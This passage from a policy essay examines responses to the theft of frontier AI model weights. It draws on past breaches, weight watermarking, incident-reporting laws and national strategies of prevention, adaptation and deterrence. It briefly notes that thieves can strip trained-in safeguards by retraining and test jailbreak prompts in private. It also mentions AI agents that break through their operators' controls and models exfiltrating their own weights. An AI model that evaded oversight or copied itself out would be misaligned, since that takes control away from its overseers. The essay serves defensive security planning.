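The files described people's relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. OPM couldn't revoke this information, so it paid for credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance. These help against criminals who open bank accounts in other people's names. But US officials blamed China, whose intelligence services were more likely to use the files to recruit informants or expose spies. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing because their absence from OPM's files could show that they weren't really diplomats. Nobody has publicly tied the loss of a particular agent to the files, so most of the harm remains unknown.

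### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of the tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows that let an attacker take over a computer through its file-sharing system. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for years and told Microsoft about it only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

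On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, someone used EternalBlue to spread a worm called WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which the White House estimated cost $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

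### FireEye's red-team tools

The SolarWinds intruders stole the red-team tools that the security company FireEye used to test its customers' defences. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December 2020, within weeks of noticing the intrusion and before it had seen anyone use the tools.

With the announcement, FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that help security software recognise the tools. It also listed 16 software flaws that customers should fix first. The software's makers already knew about any flaws the tools exploited. Nobody seems to have publicly linked a major attack to the tools since. That is only weak evidence that the countermeasures worked, because Russian intelligence had capable tools of its own and may never have planned to use FireEye's.

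### What a lab's plan would contain

No frontier developer appears to have published a plan for responding to the theft of its weights. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. California requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but its definition of these incidents covers a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template framework with a section on readiness for serious incidents. Developers may have private plans, and publishing some details would help a thief, but hospitals and software companies can't prepare for their part in a plan they haven't seen.

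The table lists six possible parts of a plan and, for each, the closest step a developer has publicly taken. None of these steps amounts to a published plan for that part.

| Part of the plan | Earlier case that bears on it | Closest public step by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the theft | OPM missed a second intruder | Anthropic's target of central records for all critical AI development work |
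| Trace copies | Meta's leaked LLaMA weights, described below | None |
| Replace credentials | RSA sent out new tokens | Anthropic cut off contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of a tip |
| Warn government and those at risk | FireEye announced its theft early | Anthropic's proposal for a duty to report thefts |
| Release defences | FireEye published detection rules | Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5, which could give some defenders a head start |
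| Deny the thief hosting and chips | Meta asked websites to remove LLaMA | Meta's requests, which failed |

### Confirming the theft and shutting the thief out

A developer may start with ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained rise in outgoing traffic. Its investigators need to know which model was copied, whether the copy is complete, and whether the thief also took the software that runs it. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break through their operators' controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that these include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before systems resume work. The same practices would also suit a theft of weights.

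Replacing passwords and keys can stop the same intruder from taking the next model. OPM's reset failed because it removed only the intruder OPM knew about. A developer should therefore replace every credential that any intruder might have reached, and keep searching for other intruders afterwards.

A thief with the weights can try millions of manipulative prompts in private and then use the successful ones on the developer's own service. The developer might therefore have to retrain the model that still serves customers, strengthen the filters around it, or retire it early.

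### Tracing copies with a watermark

A developer that finds a suspicious model would want to know whether it is the stolen one and which server it came from. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark for this purpose, a 128-bit message hidden in the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy.

In simplified form, the developer stores each bit by making tiny changes to R weights. It chooses a secret pattern of numbers rᵢ, each +1 or −1, and adds γbrᵢ to each weight wᵢ, where b is +1 or −1 depending on the bit and γ is the size of the change. To read the bit later, the developer multiplies each weight in the suspicious copy by its number in the pattern and takes the average:

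(1/R) × Σ rᵢwᵢ = γb + noise

The original weights don't follow the secret pattern, so they mostly cancel out and leave noise of about σ/√R, where σ is the normal spread of the weights. Brown and colleagues set γ at 6σ/√R, which makes the signal six times as large as the noise. If R is 10,000, for example, each weight moves by only 6% of that spread. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, so a developer could easily give each data centre its own mark.

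Brown and colleagues retrained a marked model on 1.2 million tokens to test whether a thief's further training would erase the mark. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. That code can repair only about 7 wrong bits in 511 (1.4%), so the error rates in the test must have been well below 3%.

The test was mild compared with what a real thief might do. The retraining in the same paper's compression experiment used about a billion tokens, some 800 times as many as in this test, and the paper reports no test of whether the watermark survives compression. Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A thief who obtained two copies with different marks could subtract one from the other to find the changes.

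Even a watermark that nobody can remove is useful only if the developer can examine the stolen weights. Police might seize a criminal's copy, or an activist might publish one. If the weights were published, the developer would recognise its own model anyway, but the watermark could show which data centre they came from. An intelligence service that runs the model on its own servers would never hand over the file. Brown and colleagues call the watermark effective and cheap, but the evidence that it is effective against states is weaker than the evidence that it is cheap.

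### Warnings and defences

RSA waited for an attack before it offered most customers new tokens, while FireEye warned people before it knew of one. The better choice depends on what delay costs. Suppose a false alarm would cost $20 million in wasted work, and a month's delay would cost $200 million if the theft is real. (The figures are invented.) If p is the chance that the theft is real, the developer should warn people now when

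p × 200 > (1 − p) × 20

This works out to any p above about 9%, so the developer shouldn't wait until it is sure. It could begin with a confidential warning to the government and a few software companies, which would do less harm if mistaken.

A warning about stolen weights should suit the thief's likely aims, which OPM's offer of credit monitoring did not. If a gang stole a model that is good at finding software flaws, hospitals and utilities should be warned early because gangs often demand ransoms from them. If a foreign intelligence service stole it, defence contractors may be in more danger.

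A developer whose model has been stolen would find it harder to release defences than FireEye did. FireEye's tools were fixed programs with features that security software could recognise, but a model can write a new program for every attack, so a list of 300 rules won't cover what it can do. The developer can still use its own copy to look for the software flaws that the thief's copy would probably find, and report them privately to the people who maintain the software. It could also tell companies that make DNA to order which dangerous biology requests the model can help with, so that they can improve their screening.

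EternalBlue shows why patching should begin before a theft. Real patching rates vary widely, but suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a fix every 30 days. After 59 days, the gap between Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue and the WannaCry attack, about 26% would still be vulnerable. After 120 days, about 6% would be, or 60 million machines out of a billion. Whether safeguards built into the weights can survive theft is a separate research question.

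### Denying the thief computers

If a thief publishes the weights, the developer can ask the websites hosting them to take them down. Meta tried this in March 2023, after someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model it had shared only with approved researchers. It sent removal requests to sites that hosted the files or helped people download them, but the weights kept spreading through file-sharing networks. LLaMA was small enough to run on hardware many people owned. A frontier model would attract fewer hosts because few people have enough computers to run it.

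A thief who wants to keep the weights private may still rent chips from a cloud company. The developer could give cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the files to search for, but a search for an exact match would fail if the thief had changed even one weight. Confidential computing, which protects a developer's weights from the machine that hosts them, would also hide a thief's copy from the cloud company. Cloud companies would probably do better to check who is renting very large numbers of chips. None of these measures would stop a state that has its own data centres. Only limits on the state's supply of chips, such as export controls, would help in that case.

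### Legal duties to report a theft

A developer that discovered a theft today might not have to report it under California's main AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

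The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", so on a literal reading it doesn't cover a theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet. The definition of that term also includes harm from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage, if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A gang that closely directed a stolen model might therefore do that much damage without triggering the duty, as long as nobody was injured.

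New York's legislature came closer to making theft itself reportable. An earlier version of its RAISE Act, as summarized in the National Law Review, listed theft of weights among the incidents to report if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version also makes theft reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has an incident-reporting law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

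The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no such condition. The text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and defines it as unauthorised "access or transfer" from secure storage, by a person or by the model itself. A company that has signed the code must report such a breach within five days of learning of it or having good reason to suspect it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Resolving it means repairing the harm "if possible" and reducing the remaining risks, so a company could close the case while the thief still had the weights.

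Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it's less clear whether a developer would have to report the theft of a model it uses only internally.

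In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a US rule that would require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. The rule would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer also exceeds set levels of revenue or research spending. The lower compute threshold will matter more as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

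| Rule | Is theft alone reportable? | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days | Voluntary, under a binding act |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | 15 days | Not law |

California may revise its law. In August, OpenAI asked for amendments to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Governor Newsom presented an expert panel's recommendations for making AI safer (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The simplest improvement for thefts would be to delete the condition about death or injury.

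A White House task force said in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process, which is to cover breaches and hacks. That could include a theft of weights, but the demand comes from the task force rather than from an act of Congress.

All the deadlines in the table start when the developer learns of the incident. The median dwell time for espionage in Mandiant's cases was 122 days. If a theft went unnoticed that long, a company with 15 days to report could wait until day 137, and one with 5 days until day 127. Faster detection would therefore gain much more time than a shorter deadline.

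Reporting a theft to the government also doesn't warn the people at risk. In California, the reports are exempt from public records requests. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, but it may redact what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual summary, due in 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined information. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to tell hospitals or software maintainers about a theft, so someone in government would have to warn them.

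Hoefer points out that the more candid a report is, the more useful it is to a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to show what the company knew and when. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports, including reports of near misses. Without some protection for candid reporting, a developer whose weights are stolen has much the same reason RSA had to say as little as possible.

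## What a national strategy that assumes theft would require

Quick reporting of a theft of weights would help a government respond, but the government also has to plan for thefts that nobody detects. In the early 2010s, the US military similarly had to work out how to fight a war using networks that hostile states had already entered.

### The Defense Science Board's plan

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from the most capable states. In military exercises, small red teams using tools from the internet had disrupted operations so badly that the organisers typically had to restart the exercises without the cyberattack.

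Spies had also stolen weapons designs and information about how American forces use the weapons. The task force thought this could save an adversary years of work on countermeasures. Nobody could undo the theft, so the military had to plan for its effects as well as for intruders still on its networks.

The task force sorted attackers into six tiers, mainly by how they get the flaws they exploit.

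| Tiers | How the attacker gets in | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Uses flaws that are already public | Ordinary defences |
| III and IV | Finds new flaws | Defences, plus plans to limit the consequences |
| V and VI | Creates flaws, for example by altering hardware before delivery; Tier VI adds spies and works on a large scale | Deterrence |

Tier VI resembles RAND's top-tier state attacker. One of the report's examples of this tier is a Soviet operation that hid transmitters in 16 typewriters at American missions in Moscow and Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The United States learned of it only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service, and about 25 NSA engineers needed X-rays to find the devices. The malware that reached a classified network on a flash drive in 2008 ranked only in Tier IV.

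AI models blur these tiers. In 2013 an attacker needed rare skills to find new flaws, but a gang with a stolen model like Mythos could find them without those skills.

The task force found no way to eliminate the threat, the weaknesses of military systems or the consequences of an attack. Testers can find weaknesses in a system but cannot prove that it is secure. The Pentagon also relied on commercial chips with billions of transistors, which nobody could check completely. The task force concluded that protecting every system against Tiers V and VI was neither feasible nor affordable.

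It proposed protecting a small part of the force properly instead. The Air Force might choose 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds, cut them off from shared support systems, and use them for nothing else. Suppose, for illustration, that isolation makes each aircraft 10% less useful. In a war without cyberattacks, the Air Force loses the equivalent of two aircraft. If a cyberattack grounds every connected aircraft, it still has the equivalent of 18.

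The protected core would also include some submarines, the nuclear forces and the communications needed to command them. An enemy could then expect retaliation even after a successful cyberattack. The task force believed the United States could identify who was behind a catastrophic attack, because an operation that large usually leaves clues.

### What the United States adopted

Congress gradually took up parts of the plan. The defence act for fiscal 2016 ordered an evaluation of the cyber vulnerabilities of major weapon systems. A second task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017), called the protected core a "thin line" and proposed that the NSA run an elite red team to test it. Federal law now provides for a very similar programme. According to PolicyRisk's *Strategic Cybersecurity Program*, which reprints the statute, an NSA office must look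 for weaknesses in the systems behind four missions: nuclear deterrence, some long-range conventional strikes, offensive cyber operations and homeland missile defence.

The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that Congress drew on the 2017 proposal. The statute requires officials to find weaknesses and track repairs, but it doesn't require them to keep any forces separate, which was the central idea in 2013.

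Early results were poor. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) found that testers with fairly simple tools could take control of weapon systems under development and mostly go unnoticed. Some officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic. The tests dated from 2012 to 2017, and weapons take years to develop, so the results partly reflect decisions made before the 2013 report. But seven years after that report, a classified assessment of the nuclear command system still alarmed Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress Fears DoD Not Prepared For NC3 Cyber Attacks* (2020). An AI strategy that took as long to put into practice would be out of date by the time it took effect.

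### Finding out whether a rival has the model

The 2013 task force considered American intelligence on rivals' cyber capabilities inadequate and wanted spy agencies to make it a higher priority. In *After Mythos*, a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino similarly want the Director of National Intelligence to track rivals' AI computing power, models, research and talent. Officials would agree on warning signs in advance and tie each sign to a response, such as stronger export controls or more investment in automated defence.

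Some signs might point to theft. A rival's models might suddenly improve without the large training run that such a jump would normally need, or its hackers might start finding flaws of a kind that only one American model had found before. Suppose a government puts the chance of theft at 20%, then sees a sign that would appear in 60% of cases if a theft had happened and in 15% if it hadn't. The chance of theft becomes

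(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%

The government may never get much closer to certainty about whether a rival stole a model, because good work by the rival's own researchers could produce the same signs as theft. Many decisions don't require certainty. Hospitals, for example, need the same software fixes whether the rival stole its model or trained it. The difference matters more for finding the leak and deciding whether to punish anyone.

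### What a thief can do with its chips

A government that suspects a theft next needs to know how much the thief can do with the model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. Stolen weights supply the capability but not the chips. The number of AI agents that a thief can run at once is roughly

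N = (C / m) × a

where C is the number of chips the thief can spare, m is the number needed for one copy of the model, and a is the number of agents that one copy can serve.

A two-terabyte model needs at least 11 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, about the capacity of NVIDIA's B200, and perhaps 16 to leave room for its working data. The table assumes 16 chips and 50 agents per copy. The number of agents per copy and the project sizes are invented.

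| Use of the stolen model | Agents | Chips | Would a shortage of chips stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search one widely used program for flaws | 50 | 16 | No |
| Attack thousands of companies at once | 5,000 | 1,600 | It might stop a gang, but not a major state |
| Automate a large research programme | 500,000 | 160,000 | It could, even for a major state |

If export controls halved a state's spare chips from 160,000 to 80,000, they would halve its research programme but leave its hackers almost unaffected. Chip limits are therefore a good reason to worry less about a rival overtaking the United States with one stolen model, but they do little to reduce the threat of cyberattacks.

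In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the worst case, in which a rival steals a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models begin to speed up progress dramatically, and uses it to build better ones. A rival with a quarter of the victim's chips could run only about a quarter as many copies of the model, so it should fall behind again. But Aschenbrenner thinks China could build data centres and power plants faster than the United States. If so, an estimate of how many copies China could run, based on the chips it has today, would soon be too low.

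### How long a lead lasts

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Rosen and Covino wrote that China's AI companies were seven to eight months behind the American frontier. They also give an estimate that model performance doubles every four months. Together, these figures imply that the best American models were 3.4 to 4 times ahead, though "performance" is a loose measure. A thief who stole the latest model and couldn't improve it would be four times behind again after eight months.

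A defence plan that relies on an eight-month lead will expire even if nobody steals anything. Theft brings the date forward. Let G be the time a rival needs to match an ability by its own efforts, and let λ be the average rate of theft, as in the earlier formula for secrets that one theft destroys. The chance that the developer still has the ability to itself after time t is e^(−λt) until G, and zero from then on. Adding up this chance over time gives the average length of the head start:

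H = (1 − e^(−λG)) / λ

If the chance of theft is 50% a year, λ is 0.69. An eight-month lead then gives an average head start of 6.4 months, and a two-year lead gives one of 13 months. Theft takes less than two months off the short lead and 11 months off the long one.

So when a rival is close behind, a government has to prepare quickly, however likely it thinks theft is. It could have much less time than the average, since there is a 37% chance of a theft within the eight months and it could come in the first week. The formula also gives a different result for a country such as North Korea, which might need many years to build a frontier model by itself and could save most of that time through theft.

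A government that can't count on a lead can borrow the idea of a protected core. It would identify the systems that must keep working even if an enemy has the best American model, and protect those first. The 2017 task force singled out electric power, because military bases depend on it, and advised against connecting new nuclear systems to networks by default. It also recognized that private companies own much of this infrastructure and would need a way to recover the cost of protecting it. For AI, the list might also include hospitals and water supplies. Some of these systems could keep manual controls that work without a network.

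### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release. It gave selected organisations access first, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

The head start was never complete or likely to last. Contractors gained unauthorised access to the model for about two weeks that same April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar abilities by the time Rosen and Covino wrote. They estimated that Chinese companies would catch up around the end of 2026. According to one blogger, the freely available GLM 5.3 already matched the later Mythos 5.

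Even a short head start is useful, because a flaw fixed in the first month is closed to every later attacker. But a defender has to find the flaw, the software's maintainers have to fix it, and users have to install the fix. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, defenders remove only about half the danger (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Rosen and Covino therefore think restricted access works only if agencies and companies quickly share what they learn, and they want a central federal hub to pass on warnings. Organisations with early access also tend to protect their own systems first, which could leave a small water utility as exposed as before.

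OpenAI, Anthropic and others stated the time limit in an open letter in August 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories expected AI to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. They urged companies to use the "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

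The second example began on 2 December 2026, when the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, supported the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explained part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company discovered flaws in cryptography that much of the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't have these flaws. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the change to their own systems from several years away to the first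 half of 2027.

Their stated reason was that "American labs are not the only research labs". This argument is about rediscovery rather than theft, and it is strong because two companies had already made such discoveries independently. Theft would have the same effect and might be quicker. A thief wouldn't need the model's weights, only a written account of the attack, which could fit on a few pages. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that the companies are not publishing their methods, and Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) reports that they have restricted access to the research.

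A rule that cryptographers usually credit to Michele Mosca shows why the date matters. Let x be the time a message has to stay secret, y the time the migration takes, and z the time until an enemy can break the old encryption. The last message under the old system goes out after time y and has to stay secret until x + y. An enemy who records it will be able to read it too soon if

x + y > z

Suppose an enemy will learn of the weakness in two years, and that it exposes encrypted messages rather than only digital signatures. A six-month migration would protect payments that have to stay secret for a day, but a three-year migration would leave those sent in the third year exposed. A diplomatic cable that has to stay secret for ten years is at risk on either schedule if it is sent before the migration, so whoever sends such cables should migrate first.

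The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when. Announcing the weaknesses alerted other researchers to their existence. Silence would have kept that hint from rivals, but it would have left thousands of organisations with no reason to hurry. If at least one rival was likely to find or steal the weaknesses within a few years, announcing them without the details was probably the better choice.

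### The case for prevention first

Aschenbrenner puts security ahead of everything else. In the chapter "Lock down the labs", he argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race. He expects theft if nothing changes but thinks the government could help make it unlikely. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights even if private companies made an all-out effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

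Aschenbrenner disagrees with people who think the United States would stay ahead even if its models were stolen. He argues that China might build faster and take fewer precautions. Even a narrow American win, he says, would leave little time for safety, and Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same model. He accepts that security would slow research, but thinks a country is better off with 90% of its normal progress than with an advantage that others immediately steal. That comparison is fair only if the security prevents the theft.

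Events since 2024 have complicated Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets. Two years later the gap was seven or eight months. Chinese companies may have stolen some techniques, but they may also have discovered them independently or learned from American models by distillation. To the extent that they relied on discovery or distillation, locking down the labs would have gained the United States less time than he hoped.

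Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, makes a more cautious proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The US government would spend two to three years developing the hardware, software and buildings for SL5 without yet requiring anyone to use them. Suppose the tools take three years to develop and the country gets one year's warning that a model will become critical to its security. Without the sprint, that model would be exposed for two years. A small secure facility could also house a model whose danger was discovered only after training.

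Nevo doubts that companies will do this alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and compete with one another. The full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Under the proposal, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would also attack important AI systems every quarter, which would extend the Pentagon's red-team practice to AI companies.

Heiding and Inglis, who cited the catalogue of Chinese espionage, also put prevention first. Rosen and Covino list protecting weights first among their ten recommendations, and suggest a small pilot to find out what secure inference would cost. But they write that America's adversaries will eventually have abilities like those of Mythos, and most of their other recommendations would be useful even if prevention failed.

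### The case for adaptation first

Helen Toner of CSET took a different view in an April 2025 essay. The first company to reach a new ability spends a great deal, but the cost then falls as chips and methods improve, until many others can afford it. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare. Project Glasswing comes close to putting this idea into practice.

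From this point of view, theft shortens the buffer but doesn't change what defenders have to do. The same preparations work if a rival trains its own model or a company publishes one, which is an advantage over a plan built around guarding weights. Stopping the spread permanently would be much harder, since governments would have to control ever smaller computers as costs fell.

Adaptation may take longer than the buffer allows. Companies can patch a program in days, but Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to new cryptography to take several years before they sped it up, and a hospital may need longer to replace old equipment. For some dangers, such as a newly designed disease, there might still be no defence when the buffer ends. Adaptation also can't do much about the theft that worries Aschenbrenner most, because no software fix protects a country from a rival whose AI research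 has suddenly sped up.

### The case for deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are vulnerable, so a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage it, first by hacking its training runs and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep this situation stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow outsiders some view of what happens inside them.

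Theft plays a smaller part in this plan. Hendrycks and colleagues want tight control over chips, and they want strong information security mainly to keep weights away from terrorists and small hostile states. If a major power stole a model, its rivals could still threaten the data centres that ran it. That threat would be credible against a research programme that needs 160,000 chips in a few large buildings, but almost useless against someone running the stolen model on 16 chips in an unknown location.

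States could also try to deter the theft itself. A thief who expects to gain B should hold back if

q × P > B

where q is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the thief, and P is the cost of the punishment. If the weights are worth $20 billion to a state and it sees a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion (again, invented figures). The 2013 task force's confidence about identifying attackers doesn't carry over well. It had in mind attacks that cause visible destruction, while a good theft may leave no trace.

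The record of deterrence is mixed. The Defense Science Board's 2017 report says that Chinese theft of American companies' secrets reportedly fell, but didn't end, after President Xi Jinping promised in September 2015 to stop it. The report also quotes James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, who told the Senate in 2017 that he couldn't put much stock in cyber deterrence because cyber weapons are hard to see and evaluate. The board's task force answered that the United States should also threaten punishments other than cyberattacks, such as sanctions.

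### How the three fit together

| Position | Assumption about theft | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention first | Likely now, but avoidable with enough effort | Keeping weights from gangs and states that are far behind | Doesn't stop rivals from building their own models |
| Adaptation first | One of several ways in which abilities spread | Software flaws and other weaknesses that defenders can fix in time | Some defences take too long |
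| Deterrence | Hard to rule out between major powers | Large, visible projects by states | Thieves who stay hidden or have little to lose |

Prevention and adaptation support each other, because defenders can use a head start only while the developer keeps the model to itself. The formula for H gives a rough idea of where extra security helps. Suppose extra security cuts the annual chance of theft from 50% to 20%. Against a rival eight months behind, the average head start grows by only one month, from 6.4 to 7.4. Against a state three years behind, it grows from 15 months to 26. A government worried mainly about China's hackers should therefore spend much of any additional money on faster fixes, while one worried about North Korea gets more from guarding the weights. Washington has to worry about both countries, so it needs to spend on both faster fixes and security.

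Deterrence is harder to combine with the strongest security. If two rival states protected their labs so well that no intelligence service could see inside, neither could tell whether the other was close to a dangerous breakthrough, and sabotaging a lab quietly would be harder than hitting it with a missile. States could reduce this danger by letting inspectors check how many chips a site uses without giving them access to the weights. Security against criminals doesn't conflict with deterrence, and both states would benefit from it.

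Other proposals try to avoid the problem by having developers decline to train models they can't secure, or by having governments place the most dangerous models under international control. Until states agree on something like that, a government has to start its slow defensive projects while the weights still seem safe. It can issue a warning or tighten an export rule within weeks of learning about a theft, but it can't replace the nation's cryptography or build a secure data centre in that time.

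## Where the comparison between networks and weights fails

Most plans for stolen weights borrow from network security, where assuming a breach has a good record. The case for borrowing is an argument by analogy. Planning for an intruder reduces the harm from network breaches, so planning for theft should reduce the harm from stolen weights. The practice works on networks because of five premises:

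1. The harm mostly stops when the defender evicts the intruder.
2. Losses come in parts, so stopping an intruder halfway saves a good deal.
3. Intrusions usually come to light.
4. Defenders see many intrusions and improve with practice.
5. The organisation that suffers the breach bears the loss and can do something about it.

The premises are false for some network breaches. OPM could not get back the background-check files that intruders had copied, and much of the harm fell on the 21.5 million people whose records were in them. But the premises are true often enough that most companies benefit from planning for an intruder. If the premises are false for weights, the success of assume breach on networks is not a reason to plan for weight theft, though doing so may still be right.

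### Whether the harm stops

A developer can't cancel a complete copy of a model the way it can cancel a stolen password, so weight theft is not a recoverable compromise. *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in the AI risk catalogue PromptRiskDB, makes the same point about leaked models, which their developers can no longer retire.

Unlike a secret recipe, though, a stolen model soon goes out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how fast this happens for METR. They use a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On their mostly software tasks the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every D months, then t months after a theft the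 best models are ahead of the stolen one by a factor of

2^(t/D)

Suppose a thief steals a model with a 27-hour horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. The best models can then handle tasks of about 86 hours, while the stolen model's horizon is still 27 hours.

The six-month factor is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which puts the factor between 2.9 and 3.6. Errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but they would affect the stolen model and its successors alike. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates slower growth for closed models, with a doubling every 5.5 months.

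| Time since the theft | Frontier's lead if horizons double every 3.6 months | Frontier's lead if they double every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4.5 times |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also catch up with the stolen one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, anyone willing to wait three months could download a model as good as the stolen one. For this reason, Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that other states would pay much for stolen weights. Banerjee also thinks a thief couldn't make money by selling access to the model, because the developer can run it more cheaply.

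Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that open-weight models take six to seven months to catch up in hacking, about twice their general lag. These comparisons cover only released models, so someone who stole a model three months before its release could have nine or ten months before an open-weight model matched its hacking ability.

A stolen model keeps all its abilities after newer models surpass it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether newer models would soon make stolen weights less valuable. Nevo thought being surpassed mattered for economic competition between countries, although a theft might still save the thief years. Nevo thought it mattered much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

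Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nevo points out that a thief can remove trained-in safeguards with further training. A model stolen in 2025 would be badly out of date by now, but it would still help a novice as much as it did on the day of the theft. The danger falls only if defenders fix the weakness that the model helps people exploit. Once a model with the same ability is free to download, the theft adds little danger, but anyone who downloads that model can get the same help.

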